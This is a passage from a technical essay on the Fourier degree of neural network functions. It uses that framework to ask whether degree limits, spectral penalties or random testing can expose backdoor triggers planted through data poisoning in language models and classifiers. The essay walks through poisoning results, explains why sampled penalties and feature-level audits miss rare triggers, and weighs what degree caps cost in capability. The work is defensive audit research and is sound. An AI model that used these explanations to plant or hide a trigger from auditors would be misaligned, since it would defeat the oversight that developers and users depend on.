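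Deliberate attacks provide the clearest evidence that training does not exclude triggers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included a small number of poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the word SUDO in angle brackets and then random tokens.

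With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the tag and still behaved normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack required about the same number of poisoned documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens.

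The tag has six characters, or 48 bits. The probability that it appears in a string of 1,000 random characters is about 3.5 in a trillion. By the 2^−d lemma, any function that detects exactly this tag has degree at least 39 in the bits. The models learned to respond to it despite a preference for low degree.

This is consistent with the experiments on small networks. Abbe and colleagues tested the network on inputs left out of the training data, whereas training on the poisoned documents explicitly rewards the unusual behavior. It is also consistent with the transformers' resistance to wrong labels, because random labeling errors share no pattern, while every poisoned document has the same tag. The tag's degree could also be much lower when measured in tokens, since the tag may consist of just a few.

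Noise in the training inputs can sometimes keep a network from learning a trigger. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers trained on noisy inputs often learn a less sensitive function than the correct one. For example, suppose the label is the AND of 20 uniformly random bits, and each bit flips with probability 5% after the label is assigned. Even when all 20 noisy bits are +1, the original bits were all +1 only 36% of the time, so the best yes/no predictor for the noisy data always outputs false.

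Poisoned data defeats this protection. Suppose an attacker inserts the 20-bit trigger into 0.1% of the examples. The noise leaves 36% of those triggers intact, which is hundreds of times more than the number that arise by chance in clean examples. When the network sees the full trigger, the best prediction is therefore still the attacker's output.

### Penalizing Fourier coefficients

Spectral regularization adds a penalty on a network's Fourier coefficients to its training objective. Most work on it comes from biology, where measurements are expensive and a few interactions between mutations often explain most of a protein's behavior. Epistatic Net, which Aghazadeh, Nisonoff and colleagues introduced in *Nature Communications* in 2021, trains a neural network to minimize its squared prediction error plus a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of its Fourier coefficients. For long sequences,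 it uses a fast algorithm to look for a small number of large coefficients. It improved the accuracy of neural networks on several datasets that relate genetic sequences to function.

Aghazadeh, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces*, analyzed the same type of objective:

mean squared error on the training data + λ Σ |f̂(S)|

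where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the correct function has k terms on d bits, and the network's error grows steadily as its parameters move away from the correct ones. Aghazadeh and colleagues proved that, with enough training examples n, the error in the parameters is at most of order √(kd/n), ignoring constants and the required confidence level. The total number of possible terms, 2^d, does not appear in the bound.

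They also trained four-layer networks on artificial 13-bit functions with 1, 10 or 18 terms. The penalty reduced the number of examples the networks needed in all three cases. One test on real data used the brightness of 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, one for each combination of 13 mutations. Two others used data on DNA repair after gene editing, with 1,521 and 287 sites. With only 30 sequences for training and validation, the penalty substantially reduced the networks' prediction error, averaged over 10 random splits of the data.

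This penalty favors functions with few terms, whatever their degree. A parity of five bits incurs a penalty of λ, the same as copying a single bit. *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Gorji et al., 2023) uses this property to help networks learn high-degree terms. According to Pavlov's *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), the bias toward low-degree coefficients hurts networks on some Boolean functions. If the correct function has one high-degree term, approximating it with many low-degree terms can incur a larger penalty than learning the term itself.

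At each training step, Gorji and colleagues randomly divide the network's 2^n Fourier coefficients into 2^b groups, add up each group, and penalize the absolute values of the sums. They get all the sums by running the network on only 2^b inputs, which avoids computing every coefficient. The penalty improved accuracy on four real datasets compared with ordinary networks and other regularizers.

### What a penalty charges a trigger

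The AND of k bits, with values 0 and 1, has 2^k coefficients of size 2^−k. A penalty on squared coefficients charges it

2^k × 4^−k = 2^−k

which for 20 bits is about one millionth. A penalty on absolute values charges it

2^k × 2^−k = 1

however rare it is. No trigger of any shape can cost less under the second penalty, because a function's largest value is never more than the sum of its absolute coefficients.

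Consider a case in which the network should always output 0, but an attacker labels a fraction p of the training examples 1 and puts the trigger in each of them. Suppose the network reaches a largest value of a on those examples, between 0 and 1. Its average loss with the absolute-value penalty is then at least

p(1 − a)² + λa

If p is at most λ/2, this is smallest at a = 0, and the constant 0 achieves that minimum, so the best network ignores the trigger. With λ = 0.01, the attacker would have to poison more than 0.5% of the examples for the best network to respond to the trigger. A λ of 0.0000032 would be enough to exclude a trigger in 0.00016% of the examples.

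The squared penalty gives no such protection. A network that computes a times the 20-bit AND has a loss of

p(1 − a)² + λ · 2^−20 · a²

With λ = 0.01 and one poisoned example in a million, the best value of a is 0.99. If the outputs are always ±1, the squared penalty has no effect, because by Parseval's identity the total weight is 1 with or without a trigger.

*WARP Logic Neural Networks* (Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues, 2026) builds networks from small logic gates and trains each gate's Fourier coefficients directly. A squared spectral penalty on a gate is then a penalty on its parameters, which takes very little compute. But the penalty applies to each gate separately. Nineteen two-bit AND gates can compute a 20-bit AND, and each looks like an ordinary gate, with four coefficients of size ½.

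Even the exact absolute-value penalty cannot distinguish a malicious exception from a useful one. It can suppress the earlier 20-bit alarm in the same way if the cases that should set it off make up less than λ/2 of the training data.

### Why a sampled penalty misses the trigger

Computing the penalty exactly for n input bits takes 2^n evaluations of the network, which is 8,192 for 13 bits but impossible for 1,000. Any estimate based on the network's outputs at sampled inputs has the same weakness as random testing, because a trigger that the sample does not contain does not increase the estimated penalty.

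The penalty of Gorji and colleagues can miss a trigger because each step uses only a sample of inputs. Suppose each sample has 1,024 inputs and the trigger is a particular pattern of 20 bits, other than the all-+1 pattern, which is in every sample. The chance that a sample contains the trigger is at most about 0.1%. If it does, the penalty on the AND is the full 1. If it doesn't, the AND's positive and negative coefficients cancel within every group, and the penalty is zero. Over 10,000 steps, the penalty would apply to a 20-bit trigger about ten times, but it would have less than a one-in-100,000 chance of ever applying to a 40-bit trigger. Meanwhile, every pass through the training data pushes the network to fit the poisoned examples.

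Adding the known poisoned inputs to the sample would solve this, but a developer who knew which inputs were poisoned could delete them. A search for large coefficients, like the one in Epistatic Net, would not help either, because each coefficient of a 20-bit AND is about a millionth and the search would discard them all as noise.

Penalties on sensitivity are also ineffective against triggers. Vasudeva and colleagues made image classifiers more robust by training them to be less sensitive, and Haris and colleagues found that rewarding stability under noise made some networks generalize sooner. But noise hardly ever changes the output of a trigger that is an AND of 20 bits, so a penalty on such changes barely affects it.

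### Frequency in images

Some research on backdoors in image classifiers analyzes the frequency spectrum of the images, not of the function that the network computes. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) splits images into slowly and rapidly varying patterns of brightness. Many common triggers, such as a small patch stuck onto a photo, added unusual amounts of rapid variation. A detector based on this difference caught 98.5% of them. The researchers then designed smooth triggers without the excess rapid variation.

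High frequency in this sense has no fixed relation to high degree. A classifier that responds to a single bit of one pixel has degree 1, although changing one pixel adds rapid variation to the image. A smooth gradient across 100 pixels contains almost no rapid variation, but a classifier that responds only when all 100 pixels match it has a very high degree. Filtering high frequencies out of images can therefore remove some triggers, but it does not limit the classifier's degree.

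## What the restriction costs in capability

A login system with one valid 64-bit password accepts one input in 1.8 × 10^19, and a backdoor with a 64-bit trigger activates just as rarely. Both are ANDs of 64 bits, so their Fourier expansions have the same 2^64 terms with coefficients of the same size, and only some of the signs differ. Any rule based only on the degrees and sizes of coefficients must therefore allow both or forbid both, and a degree cap below 64 forbids both.

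People often want an AI model to give one answer for a particular part number or obscure surname and a different answer for everything that looks similar. The capability lost to a low-degree restriction depends on how much of the model's ability consists of such exceptions.

### Rare facts and memorization

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that accurate models have to memorize. Feldman models a dataset as a mix of many groups, such as photos of one bird species from one angle, with a long tail of uncommon groups. In a sample of n examples, many groups appear only once. A lone example may come from a group with frequency around 1/n, which is worth learning, or from a far rarer group that will probably never appear again. A learner can't distinguish these cases, so it is most accurate when it memorizes every lone example whose label it can't infer from the rest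 of the data.

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 groups, where the i-th most common group has frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are the only one from their group. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. With ten equally common labels, the best achievable error rate is about 15%. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

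In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from subjects with millions of published works to those with fewer than 50, and checked about 8,900 references against bibliographic databases. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters and with the amount published on the topic. Together these two quantities explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within each family. So part of what a larger model provides is knowledge of less common things.

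The Pythia language models memorized some passages that appear at most five times in their training data (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*). Given the first 32 tokens of one of these passages, the models reproduce the next 32 exactly. Training on other text barely disturbed these memories, but it kept overwriting passages that the models had memorized through heavy repetition.

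Removing memorization also damages useful abilities. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split the weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model into components, ranked by how sharply the average training loss curves along each one. Deleting the flattest components suppressed word-for-word recitation but also damaged factual recall and arithmetic. The model could still reason logically and answer questions from a text in the prompt. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports a similar side effect in a method that reduces copying by keeping a large model's output close to a small model's. As the limit loosened, accuracy in biographies of well-known people recovered quickly, while accuracy for rare names improved slowly and leveled off lower, partly because the large model was unreliable about them.

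None of these experiments measured degree, and a fact that is rare in real text need not require a high-degree function if the model's output on gibberish is unconstrained. Suppose a model has to recognize one part number in a catalogue of 1,000, each made of 64 random bits. Distinguishing it from every other 64-bit string requires a polynomial of degree 64. If the model only has to distinguish it from the other 999 part numbers, some degree-2 polynomial almost certainly equals 1 on the chosen number and 0 on the rest, because this imposes only 1,000 linear conditions and a degree-2 polynomial on 64 bits has 2,081 coefficients.

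By the 2^−d lemma, that degree-2 polynomial is nonzero on at least a quarter of all 64-bit strings, so testing on random strings would raise false alarms about a model that works perfectly on the catalogue. A tester who ignored those alarms would lose the guarantee, and a degree-2 polynomial could just as easily sabotage a single part number. Low-degree models can therefore memorize, but only in a way that makes random testing uninformative about what they have memorized.

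### The degree of some ordinary tasks

Several basic operations have much higher degrees than one might expect. The table assumes uniformly random bits.

| Yes/no task | Input bits it uses | Degree | Rarer answer occurs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one stored 17-bit token | 17 | 17 | 1 input in 131,072 |
| Match one stored 64-bit part number | 64 | 64 | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Check whether two 64-bit strings are equal | 128 | 128 | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 |
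| Parity of 64 bits | 64 | 64 | 1 in 2 |
| Final carry when adding two 64-bit numbers | 128 | 128 | about 1 in 2 |
| Look up one of 1,048,576 bits by its address | 1,048,596 | 21 | 1 in 2 |
| Check whether one 17-bit token appears anywhere among 100,000 | 1,700,000 | 1,700,000 | about 1 in 2 |

Matching a stored string is an AND over its bits, so its degree is the length of the string in bits. Storing more strings does little to lower the degree. A model that accepts any of 2^20 stored 64-bit keys accepts a fraction 2^−44 of inputs, so by the lemma it has degree at least 44. Comparing two strings that both come from the prompt takes twice the degree of matching a stored string of the same length, because each factor of the product becomes (1 + xᵢyᵢ)/2, which contains two input bits instead of one.

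Carries reach high degree one position at a time. When we add two binary numbers, the carry out of each position is the majority of the two bits there and the carry coming in. With values ±1,

majority(a, b, c) = ½(a + b + c − abc)

The first position has no incoming carry, so its outgoing carry is the AND of two bits, which has degree 2. At each later position, the last term multiplies the incoming carry c by two new bits, which raises the degree by 2. The final carry when adding two 64-bit numbers therefore has degree 128.

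Most of the carry's Fourier weight is still at low degree. In the formula above, half the weight goes to the two new bits, a quarter copies the spectrum of the incoming carry, and the last quarter copies that spectrum two degrees higher. For long numbers, the shares approach 2/3 at degree 1, 2/9 at degree 3, 2/27 at degree 5, and so on. Dropping everything above degree 3 leaves a mean squared error of 1/9, so the sign of the remaining polynomial gives the right carry at least 8/9 of the time.

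Exact addition also requires handling long chains of carries, as in 999,999 + 1. In binary, a pair of bits can affect the final carry only if the two bits differ in every pair above it. With random inputs, a pair with 20 others above it matters in one addition in 1,048,576. A model that ignored such chains would almost always pass a random test but could not do exact addition. Simple models can miss rare exceptions in other tasks too, but long carries are an ordinary part of addition.

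Looking up a bit by its address is cheap by comparison. With k address bits and 2^k data bits, the function is

Σ [address = a] · yₐ

where a runs over all 2^k addresses, yₐ is the data bit stored at a, and the bracket is 1 if the address matches and 0 otherwise. Each bracket is an AND of k bits, so the whole function has degree k + 1. It depends on every data bit, but it reads only one of them on any given input. For k = 20, about 14.5 million random tests would give 99.9% confidence that a model of degree at most 21 does the lookup correctly everywhere.

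People more often look things up by content, such as finding the phone number listed next to a name. If each name is a single 17-bit token and exactly one entry matches, the function compares the requested name with every name in the list, multiplies each result by one bit of the adjacent number, and adds the products. Its degree is 2 × 17 + 1 = 35, so the same test would take about 237 billion runs, or 237 days at a billion runs a day. The degree is only 3 when counted in tokens instead of bits, but the guarantee is then much weaker because each token value is rare.

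The last row of the table may be the most discouraging. The number of times a token appears is a sum of 17-bit ANDs, so it has degree 17. The indicator for whether the token appears at all is 1 minus the product, over all 100,000 positions, of 1 minus the AND at that position. Every factor has a nonzero degree-17 term, and the factors share no bits, so the product has the highest degree possible. A degree cap therefore rules out an exact yes-or-no answer to "does this word appear in the document?", even though neither answer is rare on random strings.

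### Reading a whole prompt

A prompt of 100,000 tokens at 17 bits each has 1.7 million bits, and a yes/no output that depends on all of them must have degree at least 19. Wellens's refinement of the Nisan–Szegedy bound shows that a yes/no function of degree d depends on at most 4.394 · 2^d bits, which is 1.15 million at degree 18. Degree 21 is enough, because a decision tree of depth 21 can contain 1.7 million questions, each about a different bit.

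Degree 19 is low enough to test, because any two different functions of that degree disagree on at least 1 in 524,288 inputs, and about 3.6 million random tests would find a disagreement with 99.9% confidence. But understanding text requires much more than using every bit of it. A function of degree 19 can recognize one particular 17-bit token in a fixed position, but it cannot recognize two in a row, which takes degree 34.

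At degree 3, a yes/no output could depend on at most 12 of the 1.7 million bits, fewer than it takes to encode one token. A real-valued score could depend on all of them, but it would have about 8 × 10^17 possible terms. Storing a two-byte coefficient for each would take 1.6 million terabytes. For comparison, Pavlov computes exact Fourier transforms for inputs of up to 28 bits, which have 268 million coefficients.

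A model can multiply a few learned linear functions together instead of storing each term separately, which produces many terms from far fewer weights. With 1.7 million inputs, 1,000 products of two linear functions need 3.4 billion weights, while a complete list of the degree-2 terms has 1.4 trillion entries. Most practical polynomial models use some version of this, and their degree depends on how many times they repeat the multiplication.

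### Low-order models in practice

Low-order models work best on tabular data, such as medical or financial records. In 2013 Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues introduced additive models with pairwise interactions, which sum one learned curve for each feature and one learned surface for each of a selected set of feature pairs. They found these models nearly as accurate as unrestricted ones on a number of real datasets. The models are also readable, and in a 2015 study of pneumonia patients, Caruana and colleagues could see that their model treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had given asthma patients more intensive care, but acting on it would have been dangerous.

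These models have degree 2 in the features but can have a higher degree in the bits. A curve can assign one exact age a different value from all other ages, so a feature stored in 7 bits can contribute terms of degree 7, and a pair of such features can contribute terms of degree 14.

Gradient-boosted trees, another standard method for tabular data, add up many small decision trees. If L and R are the functions computed by a tree's two branches, and x = ±1 is the answer to its first question, the tree computes

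½(L + R) + ½x(L − R)

where L is the branch for x = +1. Each level of questions therefore adds at most 1 to the degree, and a sum of depth-5 trees has degree at most 5 in the answers to the questions. A developer who sets a maximum tree depth is already capping the degree of the score. As always, a cutoff on that score can undo the cap.

Polynomial models have also done well on images. MONet, which Yixin Cheng, Grigorios Chrysos and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the usual activation functions with multiplication and performs about as well as modern image classifiers. It achieves this by stacking many layers to capture the high-degree interactions that a low-degree guarantee has to prevent.

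A bilinear layer shows how quickly this happens. It computes pairs of linear functions of its input and multiplies each pair together:

(w · x)(v · x)

where w and v are learned weights. If the inputs to the layer have degree d, its outputs can have degree 2d. Stacking L such layers can therefore reach degree 2^L, or 4,096 with 12 layers. To build an AND, the first layer multiplies the factors (1 + xᵢ)/2 in pairs, the second multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. Five layers are enough for a 20-bit trigger, and 12 layers can detect a trigger of 4,096 bits.

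A network of four bilinear layers has degree at most 16, whatever its weights. If its output were the final behavior, with no cutoff afterward, and the intended function also had degree at most 16, about 450,000 random tests would be enough to find any disagreement between them with 99.9% confidence. This assumes the tester can detect a disagreement of any size.

Language models have used bilinear layers only alongside other components. In a 2020 comparison by Noam Shazeer, transformers with bilinear layers predicted text better than transformers with standard ones, and slightly worse than the best alternatives. But those transformers kept ordinary attention, which uses the softmax function and so isn't a low-degree polynomial. Even attention without softmax multiplies three quantities that depend on the input, which can triple the degree. A bilinear layer after it can double the degree again,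 so one block can raise the degree sixfold and two can reach degree 36.

Networks of logic gates behave in the same way. Gerlach and colleagues store 2^n Fourier coefficients for each gate with n inputs, and they prove that no smaller number of parameters can represent every possible gate. A six-input gate needs 64 parameters, compared with 1.8 × 10^19 in an earlier method that gave every possible gate its own weight. The number of parameters still doubles with each additional input, so practical networks combine small gates in several layers. Two layers of six-input gates are enough to compute an AND of 36 bits.

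Models that work directly with Fourier terms remain far behind leading systems. In February 2026 Pavlov reported perfect accuracy on selected operations with two to four input bits. For the majority function on 16 bits, the best accuracy was 86%, and that required specifying in advance that the order of the bits doesn't matter. An unreleased OpenAI model, meanwhile, proved the weaker form of the Gotsman–Linial conjecture. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since far more computing power has gone into unrestricted models. Still, no published model with a fixed low degree is close to working as a useful general assistant, let alone doing research mathematics.

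### Low-order copies of language models

A large model's behavior may already be close to low-degree, in which case the restriction would reduce its capability only a little. Some evidence comes from work that explains a model's response to a single prompt. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) deletes random parts of a prompt and records how the output changes. Each word or sentence is represented by a bit that marks whether it is still present, so the model's output is a function of these bits and has a Fourier expansion.

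The method assumes that only a few terms matter. It chooses deletion patterns so that many Fourier coefficients add together in known groups, then repeats the measurements with shifted patterns, which reverse the signs of some terms. If one term dominates a group, the sign changes identify it, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. The method subtracts each term it finds and searches again. Kang and colleagues set it up to look for terms with up to about five inputs.

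R² measures the quality of the resulting expansion. It is the share of the variation in the output that the expansion reproduces on new random deletions, so a value of 1 is perfect.

| Task | Parts of the prompt | Average number of terms | R² with interactions | R² with single-part effects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie review sentiment | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Movie review sentiment | 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
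| Movie review sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a paragraph (DROP) | 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Questions about a paragraph (DROP) | 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Questions across articles (HotpotQA) | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Questions across articles (HotpotQA) | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

For a review of more than a thousand words, 82 of the over 2^1,000 possible terms reproduce 71% of the variation, which is impressive. The results are weaker for question answering, which is closer to what people use language models for. On paragraphs of 256–511 words, the fitted terms reproduce less than half of the variation, and interactions add only 0.04 to the R² of an additive model. Both question-answering tasks used a small model with 3 billion parameters.

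Interactions matter in individual cases. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. It answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. The expansion contained a harmful four-way interaction between the two appearances of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original problem.

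*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many model runs as the earlier method, which used roughly 20,000 for a prompt with 100 parts. It relies on the observation that large interactions usually come with large terms for their subsets. For example, if three words interact strongly, pairs of those words usually do too. Boosted trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs and then extracts the Fourier terms from them. Around 200 terms are enough to match the accuracy of the full expansion on the two tasks where this was tested. The trees do worse on artificial functions whose five-way interactions have no matching smaller terms.

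Butler and colleagues cite research that they say establishes that transformers are low-degree. In this work, "low degree" means that the large coefficients involve few inputs, a form of Fourier concentration that leaves room for rare triggers. Random deletions keep each word with probability 1/2, so a 20-word trigger survives intact in one in 1,048,576 deletion patterns. Even if the trigger moved the output by ten times its usual standard deviation, missing it would lower R² by only about 0.0001.

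The unedited prompt is only one of the 2^n deletion patterns, so an expansion could have a high R² on texts with half their words missing and still be wrong about the text the user wrote. Since the method only deletes words, it can't reveal a trigger that the prompt doesn't contain. Each prompt also gets its own polynomial, so a good fit on every prompt would not make the model a single low-degree function.

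*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises a further problem with treating these expansions as evidence of sound reasoning. Kang and colleagues compared their interactions with the facts that people marked as necessary for each answer. However, people did not indicate how those facts combine, so the comparison can show that the model used the right facts, but not that it reasoned correctly from them.

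### Where a partial restriction might help

A developer could reserve low-degree models for narrow decisions. Suppose a lender's model uses 30 yes/no facts about each applicant. A score with every pairwise interaction has 466 coefficients, which a person could read in an afternoon. But 30 facts allow only about 1.07 billion combinations, so an auditor running a billion tests a day could try all of them on any model in just over a day. The restriction becomes valuable when there are too many combinations to try. With 100 facts, exhaustive testing is impossible, but a degree-2 score still has only 5,051 coefficients, and the auditor can recover them all with 5,051 runs.

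Sparse low-degree models also suit some scientific problems, such as predicting protein behavior that depends mostly on a few interactions between mutations. According to Aghazadeh and colleagues, the largest terms in the functions describing this behavior correspond to physically meaningful interactions. A sparse low-degree model loses little there, and an error on an unusual combination of mutations may do no more harm than wasting an experiment.

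For language and images, the obvious compromise is to let an unrestricted network compute features and use a low-degree model for the final decision. For example, a network might extract 50 yes/no features from a request, such as "mentions a weapon" and "comes from an authorized user", and a degree-2 formula might decide whether to refuse. An auditor could then see exactly how the features combine, but not whether each feature detects what its name suggests. If the "authorized user" feature also switches on whenever the prompt contains a secret 64-bit string, the formula won't show it, and random prompts are no more likely to reveal it than if the whole model were unrestricted. The compromise still helps the auditor, who has 50 features to investigate instead of every possible behavior of the network.

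Another design would keep the legitimate exceptions outside the model. A low-degree core would handle ordinary inputs, and a written list of exact matches would override it for particular part numbers or passwords. Conventional software can do the matching, which is the high-degree part of the computation. A tester would check the core with random inputs and people would read the list, so these checks would find any unapproved exception. People would have to decide which exceptions are useful and which are harmful, because no property of the Fourier coefficients can distinguish them.

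For factual knowledge, the list would become a database that the model consults. Two findings make this more plausible. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models reliably recalled facts only about popular subjects and needed retrieved documents for the rest. In the experiment by Merullo and colleagues, the model could still answer questions from a text in the prompt after losing much of its own recall. But that model was an ordinary transformer with no cap on its degree. A low-degree core would still have to understand the question and the retrieved text, and even checking whether a word appears in a document can require the highest possible degree.
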